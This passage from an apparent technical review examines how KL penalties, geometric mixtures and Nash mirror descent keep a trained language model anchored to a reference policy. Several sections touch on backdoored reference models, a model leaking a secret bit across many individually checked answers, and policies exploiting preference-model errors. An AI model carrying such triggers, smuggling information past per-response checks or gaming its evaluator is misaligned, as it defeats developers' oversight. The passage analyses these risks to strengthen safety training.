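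Carey restates Taylor's proof that quantilizers offer the best guarantee available when an action's hidden harms could be unlimited but its hidden benefits could not. If hidden benefits could also be unlimited, only copying the reference offers any guarantee. Carey also ran small experiments on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. Quantilizers got better true scores than agents that maximised the flawed reward, but they clearly beat imitation of human play on only one task.

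### What a KL budget allows

Language model developers more often control KL divergence than the likelihood of each response, and some decoders enforce a KL budget as they generate text, as He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, do. To see what such a budget allows, suppose the reference gives the event B a probability of p. The cheapest way for π to raise this to x is to multiply the probability of every response in B by the same factor, and shrink all the others by a common factor. The divergence KL(π‖μ) is then

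x · log(x/p) + (1−x) · log((1−x)/(1−p)).

Setting this equal to the budget and solving for x gives the highest probability the event can reach. With a budget of 1 nat, a one-in-a-million event (p = 10⁻⁶) can happen up to about 9.5% of the time. At x = 0.095, the first term is 0.095 × log(95,000) ≈ 1.09 and the second is about −0.09, so they sum to about 1.

| Budget, in nats | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million event |
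|---|---|
| 0.00036 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 13.8 | 100% |

These budgets cover a whole response. Even a strict-sounding average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is why Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about the total divergence.

The table shows the worst case, and a policy may stay within its budget in a safer way. Vyas and colleagues proved that a KL budget works almost as well as a limit on each response if log(π(y)/μ(y)) is close to its average for nearly all the responses that π generates. In the 1-nat example, this log-ratio is about 11.5 for the bad responses and −0.1 for the rest, so neither value is close to the average. Developers could look for this pattern by checking the largest log-ratios as well as the average, but finding a pattern that appears in one response in ten thousand would take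 tens of thousands of samples.

A budget based on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event, is weaker still. A limit of 0.01 allows any event to become one percentage point more likely, even one that is impossible under the reference, whereas any finite KL divergence keeps such an event impossible. Cohen and colleagues also proved that when a policy maximises reward under a total variation limit, only actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, and these may be the actions to worry about if the reward is flawed.

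### Harm that adds up

All these guarantees apply to a single response to a single prompt, but developers may collect a million responses for training. At a rate of one in ten thousand, about 100 of those would be bad, and at 3.1%, about 31,000. The reference in the example would have produced about one bad response in a million.

Responses that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. Aloni Cohen (2025) proved this in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* for the copyright guarantee that Vyas and colleagues proposed. In the proof, the safe reference produces only random bits. A model can stay arbitrarily close to this reference on every prompt and still let a user reconstruct the model's entire training dataset by asking enough questions.

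A model can reveal a secret over many answers even if each answer passes a check against the reference. Suppose a model answers "heads" 51% of the time if a secret bit is 1, and 49% of the time if it is 0. One answer reveals almost nothing, but a majority vote over 10,000 answers identifies the bit correctly about 98% of the time. The user can then repeat the process for the next bit.

Long tasks raise a similar problem. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI's announcement. If an agent quantilizes separately at each step with q = 0.1, a sequence of six actions can become up to a million times as likely as it was under the reference, so a one-in-a-million plan could become certain. Applying the limit once to the whole plan avoids this, but then the agent has to choose among complete plans before it acts, when it may not know what it will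 encounter.

### Faults already in the reference

Every bound in this section starts from μ(B), so none of them helps if the reference often does the bad thing. This is especially hard to detect when the reference has a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger (such as an odd phrase in the prompt) that makes it misbehave. Then μ(B) is close to 1 on prompts with the trigger but tiny on ordinary prompts, so the reference may look safe in millions of ordinary tests.

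Kalai and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models to defeat their algorithm. Training from a reference makes this easier, because the current policy usually begins as a copy of μ and may inherit any backdoor in μ. Training the models independently doesn't remove all shared weaknesses, since some jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) work on many different models.

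The geometric mixture can suppress the reference's backdoor if the current policy does not have it. Suppose the trigger makes the reference misbehave 99% of the time but the current policy only one time in a million. At β = 0.25, the mixture misbehaves about 0.01% of the time. The same calculation removed the refusals, since the formula applies equally to backdoors and good habits.

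## Mixing whole responses and mixing token by token

The bounds and examples so far apply to geometric mixtures of whole responses. For text of any useful length, nobody can sample exactly from such a mixture. Developers mix token by token instead, and the same bounds do not carry over.

### Why exact sampling is out of reach

A developer can compute π(y)^(1−β) · μ(y)^β for any response by running both models over the text. The normaliser Z is hard to compute because it sums this quantity over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens.

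Sampling would not require Z if the developer knew the right probabilities for each next token. Let h be the prompt and the text so far, and let v be a possible next token. The sequence-level mixture chooses v with a probability proportional to

π(v|h)^(1−β) · μ(v|h)^β · F(h, v).

F(h, v) is a sum over every possible continuation of the response after v. Each term is the product of the two models' probabilities for that continuation, one raised to the power 1−β and the other to the power β. F is therefore the normaliser for a mixture of continuations. It equals 1 if the models agree about everything that follows v, and falls towards zero as they disagree more. Computing it for even one candidate token requires summing over all the text that could come next.

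A single language model needs no such factor, because the probabilities of its continuations add up to 1 whatever token came before. The mixture raises two models' probabilities to powers and multiplies them, and these products don't always add up to 1. Alami and colleagues describe the same obstacle in terms of the normaliser Z, which doesn't split into one factor per token as the mixture's numerator does.

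### Averaging the logits

The usual substitute leaves F out. At each step, the software runs both models on the text so far, averages their logits with weights 1−β and β, applies the softmax function and samples a token. A model's logits are its log-probabilities plus a constant that is the same for every token. The softmax removes this constant, so the token is sampled from exactly the geometric mixture of the two models' next-token probabilities.

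This requires one pass through each model per token, and the models must share a vocabulary. They normally do when the current policy began as a copy of the reference. The training methods in the next two sections draw their samples this way.

Let q(y) be the probability that token-level sampling gives to a whole response. At step t, the softmax divides by a local normaliser,

z_t = Σ π(v|h_t)^(1−β) · μ(v|h_t)^β,

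with the sum running over the vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of all T tokens gives

q(y) = π(y)^(1−β) · μ(y)^β / (z₁ · z₂ · … · z_T).

The sequence-level mixture m(y) has the same numerator but divides by Z, so

m(y) = q(y) · (z₁ · z₂ · … · z_T) / Z.

Each local normaliser is at most 1, for the same reason that Z is. It equals 1 where the two models give the same next-token probabilities, and its negative logarithm is the weighted sum of the token mixture's divergences from the two models. The product of the local normalisers therefore shrinks as disagreement accumulates along a response. Z is the average of this product over responses drawn from q. Token-level sampling produces a response too often if its product is below Z and too rarely if it is above. If every response had the same product, the two mixtures would be identical, however much the models disagreed.

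### A two-token example

Suppose a response has two tokens and β = 0.5. The current policy and the reference both give A and B a probability of 0.5 each as the first token. If the first token is B, the two models give the same probabilities for the second token. If it is A, there are two options for the second token. The current policy gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the reference gives them 0.01 and 0.99.

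Token-level sampling starts with A half the time, because both models give A a probability of 1/2. The sequence-level mixture also multiplies the probability of each first token by F, then normalizes. F is 1 after B and 2 × √(0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.199 after A, so this mixture starts with A with probability 0.199/1.199, or about 17%.

Now suppose A begins a detailed answer to a risky question, and the token the current policy favours next makes the answer dangerous.

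| | Starts with A | Dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy π | 50% | 49.5% |
| Reference μ | 50% | 0.5% |
| Sequence-level mixture | 17% | 8.3% |
| Token-level mixture | 50% | 25% |

Once the response has started with A, both mixtures choose the dangerous token half the time. The token-level mixture is three times as dangerous only because it starts with A three times as often. Its averaged logits at the first token don't reflect how much the two policies will disagree later.

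The previous section's bound on bad events is √(0.495 × 0.005)/Z, or 8.3% in this example, but the probability of a bad response under token-level sampling is higher than that. A similar bound holds for token-level sampling, with Z replaced by the smallest product of local normalisers among the bad responses. This product is 0.199 in the example, so the bound is 25%. The bound can be useless for long responses. If the local normalisers average 0.99 over 1,000 tokens, their product is about 0.00004, and dividing by it will usually give a bound above 1.

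Token-level sampling also doesn't produce the distribution closest to both models. In the example, its equally weighted divergence from the two models is 0.81 nats, compared with 0.51 for the sequence-level mixture.

Token-level mixing can be safer than sequence-level mixing. In an earlier example, both models gave a bad answer 1% of the time but favoured different good answers, and the sequence-level mixture raised the bad answer's probability to 4.8%. This happened because the sequence-level mixture gives less weight to answers the models disagree on, even when they disagree only about how to word a good answer. If the first token determines whether the answer will be good or bad, and the models differ only in what follows a good start, token-level sampling keeps the bad answer's probability at 1%.

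### Training a sampler for the exact mixture

One way to close the gap is to train a network whose ordinary token-by-token sampling matches the sequence-level mixture. Alami and colleagues tried this in 2024 with generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which are trained to produce each output with probability proportional to a given score. Their score was the unnormalised product of powers, which is easy to compute for a complete response.

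The training responses were meant to come from the same geometric mixture that the loss function used as its reference. Each round started from the previous policy, a version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and fine-tuned it for ten epochs on 1,000 prompts, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Performance got worse from the second round onward. It is unclear from this decline whether the network failed to match the mixture or matched it but produced unhelpful training data.

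### Correcting samples afterwards

Instead of training a new sampler, a developer can draw several token-level responses and choose among them using importance weights. A response's importance weight is the ratio of its probability under m to its probability under q. The identity above shows that this ratio equals the product of the response's local normalisers, up to the constant Z. The software already computes everything needed for these weights during generation.

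Importance resampling draws M responses and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. Independence Metropolis–Hastings goes through the same M responses in order, keeping one as the current choice. If the next response has a higher weight, it replaces the current choice. Otherwise, it does so with probability equal to its weight divided by the current choice's weight. Z cancels in both methods.

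In the two-token example, responses starting with B have a weight of 1 and those starting with A have a weight of 0.199. The share of responses starting with A falls as follows:

| Responses drawn | Importance resampling | Metropolis–Hastings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | 27% | 22% |
| 4 | 23% | 19% |
| Exact mixture | 17% | 17% |

Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) proved in *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* that this ordering is general. For any number of responses, Metropolis–Hastings produces output at least as close to the exact mixture as importance resampling does, measured by KL divergence in either direction or by total variation distance. They tested this on artificial models with four-token vocabularies and responses of three to ten tokens, small enough to compute every probability exactly. Using two responses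 instead of one removed between 70% and 95% of the average divergence from the exact mixture.

The correction is easy to break. Averaging raw logits gives the right token probabilities but the wrong local normaliser, so the software has to convert each model's logits to log-probabilities before computing z_t. Dividing the log-weight by the response length or capping extreme weights changes the distribution that the method converges to. Truncating only the combined distribution to its most probable tokens is also a mistake, because the correction cannot restore responses that the sampler can no longer produce.

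Long responses are a more basic problem. Kurennoy and colleagues showed that the number of responses needed can grow exponentially with length, because neither method can return a response that the sampler never drew. In the two-token example, the divergence of the exact mixture from the token-level one, KL(m‖q), is about 0.24 nats. Repeating the example 40 times independently produces only 80 tokens but raises the divergence to about 9.7 nats, so the number of responses needed is on the order of e^9.7, or 17,000.

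Other methods intervene before the response is complete. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that grows many partial responses in parallel and multiplies each one's weight by its local normalisers as it lengthens. From time to time, the method copies the high-weight responses and drops the others. The result approaches the exact mixture as the number of partial responses grows. The method works one byte at a time, so the models can have different vocabularies.

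A sampler can also keep the beginning of a response and regenerate only the end. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this for a related problem, described below, in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, and found an error in earlier implementations. Those implementations regenerated text only up to the current response's length, so the sampler could shorten a response but never lengthen it again. In a two-token example, the faulty sampler stayed at a total variation distance of 0.5 from its target however long it ran. Allowing every new ending to run up to a fixed maximum length removes the error.

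Finally, one can estimate the missing factor F and use it when choosing each token. Kurennoy and colleagues note that a poor estimate can put the samples further from the exact mixture than plain logit averaging does, although Metropolis–Hastings will still correct them.

### When correction has made a difference

The clearest case of a large gap is a small demonstration by Chan and colleagues. They gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and combined the two sets of probabilities to find people who fit both descriptions. The token-level product gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Words such as "a" and "my" are likely openings after either prompt, so a token-level method gives them high probability before the sentence has to name someone.

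They then scored about 200 completions for one prompt asking for a favourite "physicist and author". Those scores correlated at 0.958 with the sequence-level product and only 0.090 with the token-level product. In their larger experiments, tracking more partial responses could also improve results on actual tasks.

In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) found that a sizeable gap can have almost no effect on the reward. Their method predicts what reinforcement learning would produce for a new reward by multiplying powers of policies already trained on other rewards, and it samples by combining logits. To test whether this shortcut limited the predictions, they drew 64 responses to each of 16 prompts and reweighted them by their local normalisers. The rewards combined two, four or eight simple text measures, such as readability and vocabulary diversity, and each combination was tested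 at two strengths, one of which extrapolated beyond the ordinary mixture.

The token-level distribution diverged from the sequence-level one by 0.62 to 2.72 nats per 96-token response, and the gap grew with the number of policies. Reweighting to match the sequence-level distribution changed the average reward by no more than 0.03 standard deviations. In all six settings, it also moved the prediction further from the policy that reinforcement learning produced. In the worst case, the prediction's distance from that policy rose from 51% to 76% of the original model's distance. In theory, the sequence-level product is better only when every policy is the exact optimum for its reward, which trained policies are not.

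These averages are limited evidence about safety. When the gap was largest, the weights were so uneven that each set of 64 responses carried about as much information as seven equally weighted ones. Even with equal weights, 1,024 responses would probably contain no example of a failure that happens once in 10,000. A text measure such as readability may also have little to do with where the models disagree.

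Kurennoy and colleagues trained two versions of a small Gemma model, one to answer school mathematics problems accurately and one to answer them briefly, and mixed the two at three different mixing weights. Choosing among 17 responses with Metropolis–Hastings did modestly better on both goals than plain token-level sampling, raising accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and shortening responses by 16 to 42 tokens. The identity predicts shorter responses, because every extra token on which the models disagree lowers a response's weight. But taking a majority vote among the same responses was another 1.2 to 1.6 points more accurate, so voting is a better use of the extra samples for a developer who only wants correct answers.

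Their other experiment, which is more relevant to anchoring, mixed a model trained to be helpful with one trained to be harmless. The correction raised harmlessness scores at every weight while lowering helpfulness scores. The changes were small, at most 0.09 points up and 0.11 down on the scoring models' scale, and the same models had also supplied the training preferences. Still, the direction of the changes fits the two-token example. A sampler that avoids situations where a helpful model and a harmless model would respond differently will give up some helpful answers.

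Generating a small number of responses at once took moderately longer than generating one. Three responses took 16% to 20% longer, although they used about three times as many tokens.

Two related experiments, on single models instead of mixtures, compared rescaling probabilities at each token with rescaling them over whole responses, and reached opposite conclusions. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) studied the common practice of sampling only from the most probable next tokens. It introduced the Metropolis–Hastings correction described above to undo the distortion this causes, but the corrected text was usually less like human writing than the uncorrected text. The models were small for the time, with at most 2.8 billion parameters. Theodoropoulos and colleagues instead raised a model's probabilities for whole responses to a power above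 1, which favours responses the model already finds likely. Lowering the sampling temperature does the same thing token by token. In their tests on mathematics, science and programming, whole-response sampling beat other sampling methods in nearly all settings. Sampling exactly from a target distribution is useful only if the target is good, and token-level distortion can happen to improve a poor one.

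The gap between the token-level and sequence-level mixtures shrinks quickly as the current policy and the reference become more alike. Kurennoy and colleagues proved that if the two models' logits differ by a small amount δ, the divergence between the mixtures is proportional to δ⁴, while the divergence between the models is proportional to δ². Cutting the models' divergence to a tenth therefore cuts the gap to about a hundredth. Early in training, or under a strong KL penalty, averaging logits may match the sequence-level mixture almost exactly. After long training against a weak penalty, when the current policy has moved furthest from trusted behaviour, it may be far off.

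A developer can look for the gap by recording the product of local normalisers for each response in a batch and checking how much it varies. But this check can miss rare responses that matter. Suppose both models refuse a request in the same words 1% of the time, and the product is 1 for refusals and 0.01 for every other response. The sequence-level mixture then refuses about half the time, while token-level sampling refuses 1% of the time. A batch of 50 token-level responses has about a 60% chance of containing no refusals, and every product in such a batch is the same, so the gap appears to be zero.

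## Training against a mixture opponent: Nash mirror descent

A geometric mixture can serve as an opponent in training. The current policy π and the mixture each generate a response to the same prompt, a preference model compares the two, and an update makes π's response more or less likely. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* introduced this method as Nash-MD (Nash mirror descent) and proved that an idealised version converges.

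### Preferences as a game

Let P(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a random person prefers response y to response y′. Averaging over responses drawn from two policies gives P(π ≻ π′), the share of comparisons that π wins against π′. In a game where two players each choose a policy, let each player's score be their policy's win rate against the other's, so the two scores add up to one. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can raise their score by switching alone. This game has an equilibrium in which both players choose the same policy, and that policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

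If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. If preferences instead form a cycle, it mixes responses. In a version of the paper's example, 30% of people prefer B to A, 35% prefer A to C and 35% prefer C to B, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. B then beats A 65% of the time, A beats C 67.5% of the time, and C beats B 67.5% of the time. A reward model scores A slightly above the others, so a policy that maximises reward always answers A, and loses to B. The equilibrium policy answers A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%, and no response beats it. If the first group grew slightly larger than the other two, the reward-maximising policy would switch entirely to B, but the equilibrium policy would change only slightly.

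An equilibrium policy can be unsafe even though its answers are hard to beat in preference comparisons. If most people prefer a harmful answer to every alternative, the equilibrium policy gives that answer.

### Adding the KL penalty

Nash-MD therefore works with a regularised game, in which each player also pays for diverging from the reference policy μ:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π‖μ) + τ · KL(π′‖μ).

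The penalty has the same purpose as in training on a reward. The regularised game has exactly one equilibrium, π*, which satisfies

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ).

This is the earlier solution of the KL-penalised objective, with the reward replaced by a response's win rate against π* itself.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) proved that KL(π*‖μ) is at most 1/(2τ). The equilibrium policy cannot lose to μ in the regularised game, and its win rate can exceed a tie by at most one half, so its penalty, τ KL(π*‖μ), cannot exceed one half. At τ = 0.008, the value in the main experiment below, the limit is 62.5 nats. This is very loose, since 13.8 nats are enough to make an event with a one-in-a-million chance under μ certain under π*.

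When the penalty is weak, a fairly small bias in the preference model can make the equilibrium policy often give answers that μ almost never gives. Suppose a prompt has one good and one bad answer, and people prefer the bad one with probability p. The equilibrium policy's odds of giving the bad answer are μ's odds multiplied by exp((p − 1/2)/τ). If μ gives the bad answer one time in a million and τ = 0.008, the equilibrium policy gives it 0.05% of the time when p = 0.55, 21% when p = 0.60, and 99% when p = 0.65. With a stronger penalty of τ = 0.05, it gives the bad answer only 0.002% of the time even when p = 0.65.

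### One step of Nash-MD

Each step has a size η, which controls how far the win rates move the policy. Nash-MD then does the following:

1. Form the geometric mixture m of π and μ, with mixing weight β = ητ on the reference.
2. Work out each response's win rate against the mixture, P(y ≻ m).
3. Multiply m(y) by exp(η · P(y ≻ m)) and rescale to get the next policy.

In logarithms, with c as the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, the update is

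log π_next(y) = (1−ητ) log π(y) + ητ log μ(y) + η · P(y ≻ m) + c.

The mixture m is both the opponent and the starting point of the update. Equivalently, the next policy is the distribution p that maximises η · P(p ≻ m) − KL(p‖m). Mirror descent is the general name for updates that improve an objective while penalising distance from a starting point.

Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally likely under μ, and people prefer A 70% of the time. With τ = 0.5 and η = 0.5, the mixing weight is 0.25. A's win rate exceeds B's by 0.2 against any opponent, so each step shrinks A's log-odds by a quarter and then adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A's probability rises from 50% to 52.5%, 54.4% and 55.8% over the first three steps, and levels off at 59.9%. If the update started from π instead of the mixture, A's log-odds would grow by 0.1 every step and its probability would approach 100%.

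With only two responses, then, the choice of opponent makes no difference. The reference restrains the policy only through its share in the starting point. The opponent can matter when there are three or more responses, because a response that does well against one opponent may do badly against another.

### The convergence theorem

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proved that each step satisfies

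KL(π*‖π_next) ≤ (1−ητ) · KL(π*‖π) + 2η².

A step removes at least a fraction ητ of the remaining divergence, apart from an error of at most 2η². With a constant step size, the guarantee stalls at about 2η/τ. The theorem therefore shrinks the steps, using η = 2/(τ(t+2)) at step t, counting from zero. After T steps this gives

KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1)).

The proof splits a divergence from the mixture into divergences from its two parts, and uses this identity to bound KL(π*‖m) by (1−ητ) · KL(π*‖π) plus a penalty term that compares how far π* and m are from μ. The mirror-descent update then adds at most 2η² and a term for the win rate of π* against m. Because the penalty and the win rate both involve m, they combine into η · (1/2 − P_τ(π* ≻ m)). This is never positive, since π* has a regularised win rate of at least 1/2 against every policy. If the opponent were π, the win rate would involve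 π while the penalty still involved m, and the terms would not combine in this way.

Under the theorem's schedule, the mixing weight is β = 2/(t+2), which starts at 1, falls to 0.125 at the fifteenth step and is about 0.0002 by the ten-thousandth. The reference's share of the opponent shrinks toward zero, but the reference keeps its full influence on the equilibrium because the effect of the win rates on each update shrinks at the same rate.

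The bound is also weaker than it looks. At τ = 0.008, it is 12.5 nats after 10,000 steps and takes about 125,000 steps to fall to 1 nat. KL(π*‖π_T) averages over the responses of π*, so a small value only loosely limits how much probability π_T puts on other responses. Even at 0.1 nats, π_T could put 9.5% of its probability on responses that π* almost never gives.

### Why the last policy matters

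The theorem guarantees last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final policy approaches the equilibrium. Many older algorithms for such games guarantee only that the average of all their past policies approaches it. In rock–paper–scissors, a player who leans towards rock makes paper the best reply, which in turn makes scissors the best reply. The policies can keep cycling this way while their average settles at one third for each move. For a language model, using the average would mean storing every past version and picking one at random for each response.

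Self-play without the penalty, where the opponent is π itself, can cycle like this. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* states that self-play is not expected to converge in its last iterate even with the penalty. Shani and colleagues proved that it does converge with the penalty, also at a rate of 1/T, using mirror descent on the regularised game. Unlike the Nash-MD bound, theirs gets worse as the smallest non-zero probability under μ shrinks. In theory, then, the penalty is enough to stop the cycling, and the mixture opponent only improves the guarantee.

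### The version for language models

Nobody can update the probability of every possible response, so the paper also gives a practical version, Nash-MD-PG, where PG stands for policy gradient. For each prompt, the current policy writes y and the mixture writes y′. The preference model estimates P(y ≻ y′), and the update changes the network's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(y) · (P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/μ(y))).

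The first factor is the direction that makes y more likely. The bracket determines the size of the change and whether y becomes more or less likely. Subtracting 1/2, the score for a tie, makes the estimates less noisy without changing their average.

This gradient applies only to π's own response, and the mixture's response is used only for comparison. Suppose the mixture refuses a dangerous request, π complies, and the preference model favours the refusal. The update makes π's answer less likely, but it does not directly make the refusal more likely. Training can reward a refusal only if π generates one. A later method, IPO-MD, draws the training responses from the mixture instead.

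Nash-MD-PG departs from the theorem in several ways:

| In the theorem | In Nash-MD-PG |
|---|---|
| A separate probability for every response | A neural network |
| Exact win rates | Estimates from sampled pairs |
| An exact solution at every step | One gradient step |
| A mixture of whole responses | A mixture at each token |
| A penalty for diverging from the mixture | A penalty for diverging from μ |
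| β = ητ, which falls towards zero | A fixed β, chosen separately from τ |

The change of penalty is harmless because, at the current policy, the gradient of KL(π‖m) with m held fixed is β times the gradient of KL(π‖μ).

The fixed β has more effect because it changes where training ends up. If training converges, the policy satisfies π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ m)/τ), so π is the best reply to the mixture and generally differs from π*. The stronger penalty τ/(1−β) derived earlier applies only to m, not to the π that developers deploy. As future work, the paper suggests shrinking β during training.

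*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* tested how much these departures worsen results. In small simulations with exact win rates, Nash-MD-PG converged only when the penalty was large. The paper then fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma models with Nash-MD-PG and with an implementation closer to the original Nash-MD. The closer version beat the reference in 73% of comparisons, against 55% for Nash-MD-PG, and beat Nash-MD-PG directly in about 71%. Some of that gap may have other causes, since Nash-MD-PG came from a public software library, while the closer version used custom code and sampled responses differently.

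### The summarisation experiment

The original test of Nash-MD-PG used summaries of Reddit posts. It dates from 2023, and its models are tiny by current standards. A 3-billion-parameter preference model learned from 92,820 human comparisons and agreed with about 78% of the choices in a high-confidence test set. The policies were smaller T5 models. They all started from the same fine-tuned summariser, which was also the reference μ, and trained for 10,000 steps at τ = 0.008. The experiment compared mixing weights from 0 (self-play) to 1 (always playing against the reference). A larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each comparison:

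| Mixing weight β | Win rate against self-play | Against a policy trained on a reward model | Against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.2% | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 50.4% | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 54.5% | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 49.9% | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 45.1% | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 31.0% | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 | 21.1% | 14.8% | 94.3% |

Mixing a little of the reference policy into the opponent improved results, but mixing in a lot made them worse. The evidence for which weight is best is weaker. The dip at 0.25 is larger than the sampling error of about 2.3 percentage points, so it may reflect differences between training runs, which that margin does not cover. The paper did not tune the settings separately for each weight. It also warns against treating the results as a fair comparison with reward models, because the two approaches learned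 from different models of human preference.

The policy at β = 1 was trained only to beat the reference, yet it did so less often than any other trained policy. The paper suggests that it may have learned to exploit the preference model's errors in comparisons with that one opponent. Another possible cause is that once a policy wins nearly every comparison, the results give little information about which of its good responses are better.

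Raising β did not anchor the policy more strongly to μ in this experiment. Every policy had the same penalty, and the one at β = 1 could move as far from μ as that penalty allowed. The experiment measured summary quality but not harmful outputs, and its reference was a weak summariser that lost almost every comparison, so it provides no evidence about whether a mixture opponent preserves safe behaviour.

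The paper tested one cheaper opponent, Nash-EMA, which averages model weights instead of probabilities, and it did worse than Nash-MD-PG at low β.

### Conversations, and the cost of the opponent

Shani and colleagues extended the game to whole conversations, so that a preference model compares two finished dialogues instead of two replies. In their main test, a model learned to teach a simulated student, and Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences. A version that plays against the mixture beat MTPO (multi-turn preference optimisation), their self-play method with a KL penalty, by 56% to 44%. They suspect that a self-playing policy becomes nearly deterministic, which makes its two conversations too similar for the comparison to be informative, while the mixture keeps them varied.

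Shani and colleagues' baselines included Nash-MD trained on preferences about single turns. It lost 37% to 63% to a policy trained on a reward model from the same kind of feedback. They attribute this to inaccurate preference models, since it is hard to judge one turn without seeing how the conversation continues. They think Nash-MD optimized toward the equilibrium of a game defined by inaccurate preferences, while the reward-trained policy stayed closer to the reference.

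They also say that self-play takes fewer computing resources because it needs samples only from π. The KL penalty already requires the reference to be in memory, which weakens this advantage. But the penalty needs only one pass through the reference to score a finished response, while sampling from the mixture needs one pass per token.

### Removing the penalty's bias

Nash-MD converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) object that this equilibrium does not reflect people's true preferences. Their method, MPO, solves a series of regularised games and replaces the reference with the latest policy after each one. They prove that the successive equilibria approach an equilibrium of the original game, which has no penalty. Nash-MD could be used to solve each regularised game. COMAL, a related algorithm, also repeatedly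 replaces the reference.

Whether the bias is a flaw depends on what the reference is for. If μ is only a convenient starting point, removing its influence makes sense. But if developers trust μ to avoid something, MPO removes that protection in stages. In the earlier example of a prompt with two answers, if people prefer the bad one 70% of the time and τ = 0.5, the equilibrium with a fixed reference multiplies the odds of the bad answer by about 1.5 only once. With a new reference after each stage, the odds grow by the same factor every time, so a bad answer that began at one in a million becomes more likely than not after 35 stages.

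### Other penalties and faster convergence

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, criticise Nash-MD for being tied to one measure of distance, KL(π‖μ). The geometric mixture is derived from that divergence, so other penalties would need a different sampler. Their method samples from the current policy and adds the developer's choice of penalty to the loss.

They compared it with SPPO, a self-play method with no penalty for leaving the reference, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a model judges answers to general instructions. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, SPPO's length-adjusted win rate reached 28.5% in the third round and then declined. Penalising both KL(π‖μ) and KL(μ‖π) raised the third-round figure to 35.4%. This is good evidence for keeping a penalty but only weak evidence against Nash-MD's choice of divergence, because KL(π‖μ) alone reached 34.2% and was the best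 choice for the two other base models, from the Llama and Gemma families.

To speed up convergence, each step of *EGPO* first makes a trial update using win rates against the current policy. It then returns to the starting point and makes the real update using win rates against the trial policy. Both updates still blend in the reference with weight ητ, but the opponent is no longer a mixture. With exact win rates and a constant step size, the divergence from π* shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step, instead of falling as 1/T.

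This guarantee has little practical use for language models because it requires a step size below one divided by twice the number of possible responses. With 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses, the steps would be too small to matter. The practical version lacks this guarantee, but it did well in the Gemma experiment. It beat the reference 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the closer version of Nash-MD, and won between 53% and 56% of direct comparisons between the two. The prompts came from a safety dataset, but the score was again a win rate. The preference model used to judge the results had also supplied the training signal, so the test could not detect a policy that exploited that model's errors.

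### Exploration

Most of this theory assumes that the win rates are known. In practice, someone has to compare responses to find out which ones people prefer, and they can only compare responses that come up. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that in one constructed game, INPO, a standard iterative method, very probably makes no useful progress until its number of samples approaches the order of e^(1/(4τ)). That is about 150 samples at τ = 0.05 and about 37 trillion at τ = 0.008. The proof does not cover Nash-MD, but a mixture opponent would seldom help to find a response that is rare under both π and μ.

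The proposed remedy adds an explorer policy, which searches for opponents that expose poorly tested parts of the game. In theory this removes the exponential factor, and a practical version improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more than the other methods tested on several benchmarks. However, the responses a trusted reference model rarely gives include those developers rely on it to avoid. An explorer can bring these into the training data, and the policy will learn to avoid them only if the people or models comparing responses recognise them as bad.

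## Drawing the training samples themselves from the mixture

In Nash-MD-PG, the geometric mixture only supplies an opponent, and every update uses a response generated by the current policy π. Developers can give the mixture a larger role by drawing training responses from it, substituting it for the reference μ in the loss function, or training a model to imitate it. The choice affects whether the deployed model ends up any closer to μ.

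### The IPO loss

Calandriello and colleagues drew training responses from the mixture in a method called IPO-MD. It uses the loss of an earlier method, identity preference optimisation (IPO). Take two responses to the same prompt, and let y⁺ be the preferred one and y⁻ the other. The loss is

(log(π(y⁺)/μ(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/μ(y⁻)) − 1/(2τ))².

The gap between the first two terms measures how far π has shifted the odds towards y⁺ compared with μ. The loss is smallest when this gap equals 1/(2τ). In practice people disagree. If they prefer one response with probability p, the average loss is smallest at a gap of (p − 1/2)/τ. With τ = 0.5 and p = 0.7, the gap is 0.4, so training multiplies that response's odds under μ by about 1.49.

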